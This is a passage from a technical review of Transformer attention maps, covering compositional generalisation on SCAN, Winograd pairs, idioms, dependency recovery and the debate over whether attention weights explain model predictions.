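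Two other pairs differ in length. For example, the list matches "He hated the large clown on the floor" with "He applied to the large doctor on the floor", which has an extra word, so the sentences can't have the same sequence of codes. The divergence between their attention maps would also be undefined without a rule for aligning them. These may be errors in the printed list and not in the data behind the results. The list also pairs "He stopped every girl" with "He met each girl", whereas the paper's text pairs the first sentence with "he found each child". It would be worth checking the pairs before repeating the test.

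Even if all 48 pairs were sound, the penalty could have lowered the divergence without making the model better at recognising structure. If the penalty keeps attention scores closer together, every row becomes more even, exact zeros become rare, and the divergence falls for all pairs of sentences, parallel or not. A baseline for sentences with different structures would settle this, but it is missing.

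### When matching maps are not enough

Before the SQ-Transformer, *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention* (Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly, 2022) also let a word's role determine attention, with the roles assigned by hand. All of SCAN's primitives shared the role "prim", and every other word had its own role. One stream carried the roles and supplied the queries and keys, while another carried the words and supplied the values. The proof for the Systematic Attention Layer also applies here, with roles in place of codes, so the encoder maps for "walk around left" and "jump around left" are identical whatever the model learns.

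Chakravarthy and colleagues also tried two additions. In one, they set every cross-attention weight of 0.08 or less to zero and rescaled the rest. In the other, they trained the role stream to predict the roles of the output symbols. The results on the original Add Jump task were as follows.

| Model | Add Jump accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.19 ± 0.18% |
| Attention from roles | 16.2 ± 25.1% |
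| Attention from roles, small weights removed | 85.6 ± 1.15% |
| Attention from roles, role prediction | 87.4 ± 5.6% |
| Attention from roles, both additions | 92.7 ± 3.3% |

The last four models all have a divergence of exactly zero between the encoder maps for the two commands, but one succeeds on only about one command in six and another on more than nine in ten. This is the clearest evidence that matching maps do not guarantee generalisation. The divergence also could not have predicted which of the four would succeed.

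The large effect of removing small weights suggests that a model also needs to give the decoder similar vectors for "jump" on its own and in longer commands. In training, the decoder learns to produce JUMP only from the one-word command, where the encoder has no other command words to mix in. In "jump around left", a little attention to "around" and "left" changes the vector that the decoder receives, which may then no longer resemble the one that led to JUMP in training. Removing the small weights would make the two vectors more alike. Chakravarthy and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the result of an earlier model, which achieved 98.8% on Add Jump.

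That model comes from *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). The model gives each word two embeddings, one for its function and one for its content. For each output step, a network uses the function embeddings to produce an attention map over the command. The model uses this map to average the content embeddings, and a single layer turns the average into an action. For "jump twice after look", the map should select "look" first and then "jump" twice, which gives LOOK JUMP JUMP.

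The content embedding of "jump" does not mix with the embeddings of neighbouring words before this last step. If the attention map puts all its weight on "jump", the resulting vector is the same in a long command as in the one-word command, so what the model learned from the short command applies directly to the long one. Li and colleagues also kept the previous output symbol out of the decoder's input, because it would have let the identity of one action influence the order of later actions.

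Li and colleagues encouraged their model to give "walk" and "jump" the same function embedding, but didn't force it to, as hand-set roles would. They added noise to both sets of embeddings during training and penalised long vectors, which limits how much information each embedding can carry. If the function embedding can carry little beyond what it needs to order the actions, it can't also carry much about how two verbs differ. The model's attention maps should therefore nearly match, with a low divergence between them, but Li and colleagues didn't measure this.

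They also tried the method on a small translation task with the invented word "daxy", which appeared in only one sentence pattern in training. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 62.5%, or to 100% when they also counted correct translations that differed from the reference. These percentages are consistent with a test of only eight sentences, so they are weak evidence about translation in general.

#### Too much matching

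Chakravarthy and colleagues got their best results when only the four primitives shared a role. They also merged "left" with "right", then "twice" with "thrice", and so on. Each merger makes the maps match across more commands, but accuracy was lower, which suggests that identical maps don't help in themselves. The roles in their model also control cross-attention, so the model can't direct attention differently for two commands whose roles match throughout. Broader clusters may work in the SQ-Transformer because its cross-attention is ordinary.

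Swapping the two inputs, so that words determined the attention and roles supplied the values, reduced accuracy on Add Jump to 0.22%, about the same as for the ordinary Transformer. Using words for both streams gave an accuracy of 2.8%. Separating attention from content is therefore not enough, and the abstract information has to determine the attention.

The swapped model still scored 100% on a random split of SCAN, even though its values didn't distinguish "walk" from "jump". The attention weights presumably carried the verb's identity to the output. A difference between two maps can therefore be part of how a model represents which word is in the input, as well as a difference in which positions it takes information from.

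Built-in matching isn't necessary for generalisation either. Chakravarthy and colleagues list an earlier result of 98.3% on Add Jump for T5-11B, a large pretrained Transformer with no separate stream for roles. Training may have made its maps for "walk" and "jump" similar, as it did in the 20x model, but the architecture doesn't force them to match.

### Making the whole computation match

A model can also guarantee more than matching maps. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a Transformer for symbols that are completely interchangeable, such as the variables in a logical formula. Replacing *a* with *c* throughout a formula changes nothing except the name, and their model's answer changes in exactly the same way. If *f* is the renaming and *M* the model, then

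$$M(f(x)) = f(M(x)).$$

The model achieves this by making a separate copy of the input, or stream, for each interchangeable symbol. In the stream for *a*, a vector meaning "this symbol" replaces *a*, and a placeholder replaces every other variable. The formula "a or not b" gives two streams:

| Stream | Input |
|---|---|
| for *a* | THIS or not OTHER |
| for *b* | OTHER or not THIS |

If *c* replaces *a* and *d* replaces *b*, the formula becomes "c or not d". The stream for *c* is the same as the old stream for *a*, and the stream for *d* is the same as the old stream for *b*. All streams share the same weights, so corresponding streams have identical attention maps, values and outputs.

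The streams also exchange information, mainly by averaging their vectors. An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so it doesn't matter which stream belongs to which name. Wherever a variable appears, the model puts back the vector from that variable's own stream, which keeps *a* and *b* distinct. Each variable's output score also comes from its own stream. The renamed formula therefore gives the same scores, attached to the new names.

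This is a stronger property than a divergence of zero. In the SQ-Transformer, the content of "walk" and "jump" can differ in ways that the decoder fails to handle, but in this design only the label at the end differs. To apply the design to SCAN, one would have to declare the four primitives interchangeable and treat "walk" and WALK as one symbol. A model that answered "walk around left" correctly would then have to answer "jump around left" correctly, even if it had never seen "jump".

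For models without such a guarantee, Işık and Li use a measure of consistency that needs no attention maps. It takes *n* renamed versions of one input, undoes the renaming in each answer, and counts the number *u* of different answers that remain. The score is

$$1 - \frac{u - 1}{n - 1}.$$

If ten versions lead to four different answers, the score is 0.67. A score of 1 means that changing the name never changes the answer, though the model may give the same wrong answer under every name. Applied to SCAN's primitives, the score would measure whether the outputs are the same.

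The guarantee holds only if someone specifies in advance which symbols are interchangeable, and the number of streams grows with the number of those symbols. In logic and programming, specifying them is easy because a variable has no meaning apart from its role. But two English verbs can fit the same sentence frame and still differ in meaning, and that difference can affect how the other words relate to each other.

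## When should a model attend differently to two parallel expressions?

A model may need to attend differently to two parallel expressions when the word that differs between them changes how the other words relate. Replacing "big" with "small" can change what a pronoun refers to, and replacing "kicked" with "booted" can turn an idiom into a literal description. In such cases, the KL divergence can be large when the model handles both expressions correctly, or zero when it makes a mistake. To interpret the divergence, a researcher has to decide beforehand which rows of which maps should match.

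### The trophy and the suitcase

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the limits of their strict design with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. Researchers call such a pair a Winograd schema. According to *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), replacing one word must leave the sentence grammatical but change what the pronoun refers to. The two sentences are as parallel as "walk around left" and "jump around left", but a reader links "it" to a different noun in each.

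In the strict version of the SQ-Transformer, "big" and "small" would most likely share a code, so every encoder attention map would be identical for the two sentences. The row for "it" might put most of its weight on "trophy", on "suitcase" or on neither, but the weights would be the same in both sentences. Any attention computed from syntactic roles alone has this limit, because the two adjectives have the same role.

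Jiang and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot use common sense to link the adjective to the right noun by adjusting its attention weights. That is true of the encoder, but other parts of the model could still resolve the pronoun. Suppose that three heads with fixed maps bring three numbers to the position of "it": a feature *t* of the trophy, the same feature *s* of the suitcase, and a number *a* that is 1 for "big" and 0 for "small". If *t* and *s* lie between 0 and 1, a feed-forward layer can compute

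$$\max(0,\; t + a - 1) + \max(0,\; s - a),$$

which equals *t* when the adjective is "big" and *s* when it is "small". The vector at "it" then contains the right noun's feature, although no attention weight has changed.

Cross-attention could also distinguish the two cases, since the SQ-Transformer computes it from the ordinary word vectors. A French translation, for example, needs "il" for the trophy and "elle" for the suitcase, and the decoder could look at a different noun in each case. These methods could work in principle, but the model would have to learn them for many adjectives and situations. The lower translation scores with forced matching suggest that this is difficult, though Jiang and colleagues use the Winograd pair only as an illustration and don't test it.

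An ordinary Transformer can shift its attention between two parallel sentences. In *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017) gave an English-to-French model two sentences in which "it" referred to an animal in one and a street in the other. The model translated both correctly, and in one of the eight heads of a late encoder layer, the attention from "it" shifted with the referent. This was a single example with a head chosen for display, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

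Most heads are less helpful. *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) proposed resolving pronouns by comparing how much attention each candidate noun receives across BERT's heads. *It's All in the Heads* (Tikhonov and Ryabinin, 2021) applied this method to multilingual BERT and found an average accuracy of 51.6% over six languages, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that learned from English examples which heads to rely on averaged 54.2% on the other five languages. Most of the classifier's performance came from the same small set of heads in every language, and the earlier method also improved when restricted to those heads.

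An average over all heads would hide a correct change in only a few of them. Suppose that replacing "big" with "small" makes one head swap its weights on "trophy" and "suitcase" in the row for "it", from 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.7, and changes nothing else in that row. The KL divergence for the row is 1.17 nats. A 13-token sentence in a 48-head encoder has 624 rows, so if the other 623 match, the average is only 0.002 nats. Judged by that average alone, a model that resolves the pronoun through attention would look almost the same as one that is unaffected by the adjective.

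#### The right match and the wrong one

Some pairs of texts that differ in a pronoun should produce matching attention maps. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then require the technician's pronoun again. Replacing "they" with "he" in the first sentence changes the correct answer but not its position in the text, so a model that copies the technician's pronoun should attend to that position in both versions.

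However, a model that always copies the most recent pronoun would also have matching maps, and it would wrongly answer "she" both times. Trinley and colleagues found evidence for this recency mechanism in current language models, as well as for one that binds each person to the stated pronoun and one that relies on occupational stereotypes. No single mechanism explained the models' behaviour, but a mixture of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of it. A useful prediction for these texts must therefore specify both whether the attention should stay the same and where it should go.

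### Idioms

An idiom can require different processing even when its words do not change. "At sea" is literal in a sentence about sailors but means "confused" in a sentence about a struggling student. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) studies such phrases in Transformers that translate English into seven European languages. Each model has six encoder layers with eight heads per layer.

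Their sentences came from MAGPIE, a collection of English idioms in context, with each use marked as figurative or literal. They kept about 37,000 examples of 1,482 idioms. They classified a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of a keyword, usually the idiom's noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise. One annotator per language checked 350 examples. The annotators agreed with the "paraphrase" label for 75% to 88% of the figurative examples, and with the "word for word" label for 89% to 100% of the literal ones.

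The models usually treated idioms as ordinary phrases. They translated 76% to 82% of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal uses, where a word-for-word translation is usually right.

Dankers and colleagues then compared a model's attention for figurative uses that it paraphrased with its attention for literal uses that it translated word for word. In the encoder, the words of a figurative idiom attended more to each other and less to nouns within ten words on either side. Attention from the context to the idiom was only slightly lower. In cross-attention, the translation of the idiom's noun attended much less to the English noun and much more to the end-of-sentence marker, a likely attention sink. These differences had the same direction in all seven languages. The paper plots them but doesn't give numbers, so they cannot be converted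 into a divergence.

The common idioms differ between the two groups, which alone could produce a difference in attention. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with idioms that occurred in all the categories, and with idioms of the same length, and found the same pattern. When they kept only idioms in their standard form, figurative uses as a whole no longer had consistently more internal attention, although the paraphrased ones still did. So the change in attention depends partly on whether the model recognises the idiom.

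They also tested whether removing information about figurativeness would change the translations. They trained a series of linear classifiers to predict from the encoder's vectors whether the model would paraphrase a figurative idiom, then removed the directions the classifiers used. For comparison, they did the same with information about how common the idiom's words are. The table gives the average share of an idiom's paraphrases that became word-for-word translations.

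| Target language | Figurativeness removed | Word frequency removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36% | 34% |
| German | 33% | 33% |
| Swedish | 27% | 27% |
| Danish | 32% | 27% |
| French | 37% | 30% |
| Italian | 39% | 34% |
| Spanish | 40% | 30% |

The difference between the columns averages only four percentage points, so most of the effect is not specific to figurativeness. Dankers and colleagues interpret the second column as a sign that idiomatic translations are fragile. Removing figurativeness also reduced attention within the idiom and increased attention to the context, and they see this as confirming a causal connection between attention and paraphrasing. But they changed the vectors from which the model computes both its attention and its translation, so both could have changed without one causing the other.

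Measuring the divergence between a figurative and a literal use takes care because only the words of the idiom line up. One solution is to sum all the attention to the context into a single column. In an invented example, if "sea" divides its attention between "at", itself and everything else as (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) in a figurative sentence and (0.15, 0.25, 0.60) in a literal one, the divergence is 0.10 nats. This would be a reasonable result for a model that handles the idiom correctly.

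#### Idioms in newer language models

Recent studies have found attention heads that respond to particular idioms. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) compared idioms with near copies in the language model Gemma 2 2B. For example, "kicked the bucket" and "booted the bucket" have the same syntax and almost the same literal meaning, but only the first means "died". One head in layer 2 mattered for six of the eight idioms tested. The product of the query for "bucket" and the key for "kicked" was 72, but it averaged 28 when other verbs replaced "kicked".

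Keys in this model have 256 dimensions, so if the reported products are unscaled, dividing them by √256 = 16 turns the gap of 44 into a difference of 2.75 between attention scores. The weight on the verb then falls by a factor of e^2.75 ≈ 16 relative to a token whose score stays the same. The factor is between 13 and 29 for the three other "verb the noun" idioms that Gomes measured. We would therefore expect a high divergence in this head from a model that has learned the idioms.

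*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) ranked the heads of a small Llama model by how much they favoured the figurative reading of 245 ambiguous idioms. Of the top 20 heads, 18 were in the first four layers. The researchers also placed the same idiom after a figurative or a literal context and swapped the keys and values between the two runs, while keeping the idiom's own queries. The reading shifted towards the other context, mainly in layers 2 to 6. Because they swapped the values too, the experiment does not show how much of the shift was due to the attention map.

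### Averaging over substitutions

If some attention depends on sentence structure and some on particular words, replacing the words should help separate the two. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (Jian and Reddy, 2022) used this idea to recover dependency trees from BERT's attention maps. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The method has four steps.

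1. For each word in a sentence, let BERT propose *k* replacements of the same part of speech. In "just thought you'd like to know", for example, "figured" and "knew" can replace "thought".
2. Compute the attention map for each new sentence, averaged over all the heads of one layer.
3. Build a combined map by averaging, for each word, that word's own row over the sentences in which it was replaced.
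4. Find the tree that connects all the words and has the highest total attention along its links.

The table compares trees from the original sentence's map with trees from the combined maps, all from layer 10 of the smaller version of BERT. The first three rows give the percentage of links in the human-annotated trees that the method also found, ignoring direction. The last two give the percentage of sentences in which the method linked a subject to its verb across an intervening clause, as in "The pilot that the minister likes cooks".

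| Test | Original sentence | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences of up to ten words | 55.7 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Longer news and Wikipedia sentences | 44.3 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| The same longer sentences, other annotation scheme | 56.0 | – | 59.0 |
| Subject and verb, across an object relative clause | 71.1 | 71.2 | 79.5 |
| Subject and verb, across a subject relative clause | 54.7 | 57.9 | 63.0 |

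Jian and Reddy emphasise that an earlier method found only 8.9% of the links in the fourth row. Most of the improvement over that method comes from using attention maps, since the original sentence's maps alone find 71.1%. Substitution adds 8.4 points there and about two points on ordinary text. The choice of layer also matters, as a single substitution in layers 6 to 9 changed the scores on ordinary text by at most 0.1 points.

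The gains suggest that word-specific attention obscures some structure, but a single map already contains most of what this method can recover. In one example, the original map linked "victim" to the determiner of "suspect", perhaps because the two nouns have related meanings, while the combined map correctly linked "victim" to "attacked". The score of 57.6% is not the share of attention that is structural, because the tree depends only on which links have the most attention, and changing the annotation scheme alone raised the score on the longer sentences by over 11 points. Averaging also preserves anything that does not depend on the words, including attention sinks and attention to the previous token.

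A more direct measure of how much a row depends on the choice of word is available from the same data. Let $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(k)}$ be one row under *k* substitutions, $\bar a$ their average, and *H* the entropy of a row, which is higher when its attention is more evenly spread. Then

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{r=1}^{k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(a^{(r)} \,\|\, \bar a\right) = H(\bar a) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{r=1}^{k} H\!\left(a^{(r)}\right).$$

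This quantity is zero if the substitutions leave the row unchanged, and it is at most ln *k*. With two sentences, it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jian and Reddy don't report it, but computing it for each head would show which heads respond to structure or position and which respond to particular words.

### Deciding in advance which rows should match

A Winograd pair in a 48-head encoder gives hundreds of rows to compare, and a researcher who looks at them first can probably find some that support either conclusion. It is therefore better to write down predictions before measuring. For each pair, the first step is to identify which relations between words change and which stay the same.

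| Pair | Row | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "walk around left" and "jump around left" | every word | same weights |
| trophy sentence with "big" and with "small" | "it", in heads that link pronouns to nouns | attention moves from "trophy" to "suitcase" |
| trophy sentence with "big" and with "small" | "brown", in heads that link adjectives to nouns | same weights, mostly on "suitcase" |
| "kicked the bucket" and "booted the bucket" | "bucket", in heads that respond to idioms | less attention to "booted" |
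| technician introduced as "they" and as "he" | the missing pronoun | same weights, mostly on the technician's pronoun |

The predictions depend on the kind of model. In a language model whose words attend only to earlier ones, the attention rows before "big" or "small" must be identical in the two trophy sentences, including the row for "it". These rows should not count as evidence of systematicity, and including them lowers the average divergence.

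The substitutions need checking too. Jian and Reddy note that "eat" cannot replace "thought" in their example, although both are verbs, because "thought" takes a clause as its object. Words such as determiners have few substitutes. When a variant of the method that did not check parts of speech used five substitutions instead of three, the share of determiner links it labelled correctly fell from 38.6% to 7.9%.

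Where the prediction is that attention will move, the KL divergence alone is not enough, because it has no sign. A head that moves its attention from "suitcase" to "trophy" when "small" replaces "big" has the same divergence as one that moves it the right way. For the row of "it", a simple signed measure is

$$\left(a^{\text{big}}_{\text{trophy}} - a^{\text{big}}_{\text{suitcase}}\right) - \left(a^{\text{small}}_{\text{trophy}} - a^{\text{small}}_{\text{suitcase}}\right).$$

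This score is 1.2 for the earlier example, where the weights of 0.7 and 0.1 are swapped, and −1.2 for a head that makes the opposite swap. KL divergence is still suitable for rows that should match, as long as control pairs with different structures give larger values.

The heads should be chosen using sentences other than those being compared, or the selection will favour the prediction. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that picks out a phrase's earlier mention over 10 percentage points more accurately than matching words does, which would make it a natural choice for a Winograd pair. For subjects and verbs, *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) selects a head if verbs give their highest weight to their subjects at least 10% more often than expected from always choosing the subject's most common position. Four of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2 model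 qualify.

Even well-chosen heads may not determine the model's answer. Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend to the wrong noun, for example to "bed" in "The flower by the bed is". The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means that the model continues as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the wrong noun were. The model evidently had other ways to identify the subject. A model may therefore still have processed a sentence correctly when a predicted change doesn't appear in a particular head, so its answers have to be checked separately.

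## Do attention weights explain what a model does?

When Timkey and Linzen forced GPT-2's subject-finding heads to attend to the wrong noun, the model's output still favoured the true subject. Attention weights therefore don't always match a model's output, and since 2019 researchers have disagreed about whether they explain it at all. The experiments that began the dispute used recurrent networks that classify texts, and examined one output at a time. Some of their lessons apply to Transformers, but fewer apply to comparing two inputs.

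The answer depends largely on what counts as an explanation. A faithful explanation accurately represents how the model reached its output, while a plausible one convinces people. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can be either one without the other. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative and puts most of its attention on "waste". That explanation is plausible whether or not the classifier used the word. If the classifier really relied on the number of commas, a map that highlighted the commas would be faithful, but few readers would believe it.

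### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of each word's importance, and whether changing the weights changes the prediction. They expected both to hold if the weights were faithful. Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The model then uses a single row of attention weights to compute a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

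They ranked words by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word's input, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews, but only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes of a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

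For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". The alternative weights put most of the attention on "was", and the estimated probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that prediction by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and alternative weights came close to its maximum of 0.69 nats. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are strong evidence of the disease. Moving attention away from those words changed the prediction for diabetic patients.

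Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not a ground truth, and that irrelevant words may add noise to the rankings and lower τ. They also concede that the model might never produce the alternative weights itself.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted product, film and business reviews and Yahoo Answers questions into five or ten classes.

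Some models attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. In 84% to 90% of texts, removing the sentence with the highest weight did not change the model's decision, and neither did removing a random sentence. In another 8% to 12%, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not, so the weights did carry some information. Serrano and Smith suggest that many texts repeat the same evidence, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences.

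They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should require few removals. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, ranking by gradient required fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

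Both studies thus found that attention was a poorer guide when the encoder had already combined information from different words. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) similarly reports that, in all its models, attention correlated more strongly with the importance of the intermediate vectors than with that of the input words.

### Could a trained model use those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the parameters that compute them. For a 179-word film review, a model has 179 weights but makes only one prediction, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. A trained model that made the same predictions as the original, but with different attention weights on every text, would be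 a stronger argument against attention as an explanation.

They tried to build one. They trained an adversary, a new model *a*, to copy the predictions of the original model *b* while moving its attention away. The quantity it minimised was

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $\hat y$ stands for a model's predictions, α for its attention weights, and λ sets how much the adversary gains from attending differently. They also trained a version whose attention was fixed to be even. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, for the best adversaries with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.4.

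| Task | Original model | Even attention | Adversary | Adversary's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

The trained adversaries predict as well as the original models, which confirms part of Jain and Wallace's claim under stricter conditions. But for a given change in predictions, they could not move their attention as far as the text-by-text search could. Ordinary training also does not lead to such models. With λ at zero, new models trained only to copy the original's predictions ended up with attention close to the original's, at divergences of 0.04 to 0.10.

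The column for even attention shows that learned attention added less than 0.01 to the score on two news-classification tasks (0.964 with it and 0.960 without on one, 0.942 and 0.934 on the other). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, arguing that attention cannot explain a decision the model can make without it.

In their last test, they checked whether another model can use the information in the weights. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and fixed the weights it used to combine the words.

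| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were worse than uniform weights on both film tasks, although the IMDb adversary in this test had an F1 score of 0.905 with its own weights. Its recurrent encoder had evidently moved the relevant information to the positions it attended to. The adversary's weights therefore show fairly well where it collects its information, but they are a poor guide to which words that information came from.

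### When attention can become explanatory

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the weights in these classifiers matter so little. Let $h_i$ be the encoder's vector for word *i*, $\alpha_i$ its attention weight, and *w* and *b* the parameters of the final layer. Because the weights add up to one, the score behind the prediction is

$$w \cdot \sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b = \sum_i \alpha_i \,(w \cdot h_i + b).$$

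The score for the whole text is therefore a weighted average of the scores each word's vector would get on its own. If three words have scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, every possible set of weights gives a probability between 0.87 and 0.89. If the scores are instead 4, 0 and 0, increasing the first word's weight from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.97.

Tutek and Šnajder found that in an ordinary classifier, most words in a text can have nearly the same score as the whole text. The encoder does not need to preserve the identity of a neutral word, so it overwrites that word's vector with information from its neighbours. They tried several ways to prevent this, including one they call tying, which penalises the distance between a word's vector and its original embedding. The next table shows the change in F1 score, in percentage points, when they replaced a trained model's attention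 weights with even or shuffled ones. The last column gives the average probability of the right class computed from single words, where 0.5 is neutral.

| Task and model | F1 | Change with even weights | Change with shuffled weights | Single-word probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, ordinary | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 0.712 |
| Film-review sentences, tied | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 | 0.586 |
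| News, ordinary | 95.9 | −2.3 | −3.9 | 0.887 |
| News, tied | 95.0 | −3.3 | −14.6 | 0.615 |
| IMDb, ordinary | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 | 0.625 |
| IMDb, tied | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 | 0.533 |

Tying lowers accuracy by about a point and makes the predictions depend much more on where the attention goes. Even the ordinary IMDb model loses 10 points with uniform weights, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter's model lost only about two, because it had uniform attention throughout training and could adapt to it. Training with uniform weights tests whether a task requires attention, while imposing them on a trained model tests whether that model relies on it.

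Sensitivity to the weights is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. A model could depend heavily on its attention while the vectors it attends to describe words other than the ones at their positions. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful row as one that puts most of its weight on words a human reader would consider relevant, which makes their definition depend partly on plausibility. They say the field needs data in which people have marked those words. They also describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2019), who trained models to keep their attention off chosen words without losing accuracy. Such a model could rely on a biased cue even though its attention map shows little weight on it.

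### What carries over to Transformers

An encoder like the one Jiang and colleagues trained on SCAN has twelve attention maps, while these classifiers have a single row of attention weights. Its heads also combine information from different words, which a recurrent network does in the classifiers before attention is applied. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer of each model, and they warn that attention with several heads, or between the words of one text, might behave differently.

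The problem of mixed vectors also applies to Transformers, because after one layer of attention the vector for "walk" may also contain information about "around" and "left". Adding layers may make this worse. In a preliminary test with recurrent networks on film-review sentences, Tutek and Šnajder found that shuffling the weights lowered performance by 5.0 points with one layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three.

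The averaging argument holds only within a single head. In the recurrent classifiers, a simple final layer comes directly after the average, but a Transformer's later layers can amplify a small difference in one head's output.

The tasks also differ. When a model chooses between only two classes, many different attention weights can produce the same answer. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to "jump around left" has eight actions in a fixed order, and Jain and Wallace left out tasks with such outputs. It is probably harder to rearrange a model's attention while preserving all eight actions than while preserving a yes-or-no answer, but these experiments can't confirm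 that.

### A large weight on a short vector

Two further limits follow from the equations of attention. Attention weights don't reflect the length of the vectors they multiply, which Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) take into account. Some weights also have no effect on a head's output, a problem Brunner and colleagues (2020) address. *Order in the Court* (2021), a study of how far explanation methods agree, lists both remedies.

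A head adds up the products $a_{ij} v_j$, so token *j* contributes a vector of length

$$\| a_{ij} v_j \| = a_{ij} \| v_j \|.$$

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.08 and 0.40, so the second token contributes five times as much despite its smaller weight. Similarly, an attention sink with a short value vector would look dominant in the map but add almost nothing to the output. To compare these contributions with those of the model's other components, one should measure the vectors after applying the head's output matrix, which can also stretch or shrink them.

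This affects the divergence between two inputs. If the weights change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) and the value vectors stay the same, the KL divergence between the weights is 0.092 nats, and the contributions change from (0.08, 0.40) to (0.06, 0.80). Rescaling each pair of contributions to sum to one gives a divergence of 0.053 nats. This is smaller even though the second token's contribution has doubled, because rescaling removes the growth in the total, so it is better to compare the lengths directly.

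Conversely, attention weights can match while the contributions differ. Suppose two inputs have identical attention maps, with a weight of 0.3 on the verb, but the value vector for "jump" is twice as long as the one for "walk". The KL divergence is zero, yet the weighted vector for "jump" is twice as long. Comparing lengths is also limited because it ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel, and later layers may respond to only some directions.

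### Different weights, the same output

Weights can also differ without changing a head's output, even when no two value vectors are the same. For example, if three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 0, 1 and 2, the rows (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) both give a weighted average of exactly 1. The KL divergence between the rows is 1.76 nats, but the rest of the model receives the same output from this head with either row.

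The general condition comes from counting. Let the value vectors have *d* numbers each, and let *u* be a change to the weights of *n* tokens. The change has no effect if

$$\sum_j u_j v_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j u_j = 0,$$

where the second equation keeps the row's total at one. These are *d* + 1 equations in *n* unknowns, so at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent changes satisfy them whenever *n* is larger than *d* + 1. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid row. With 64 numbers per value vector and a text of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 such directions.

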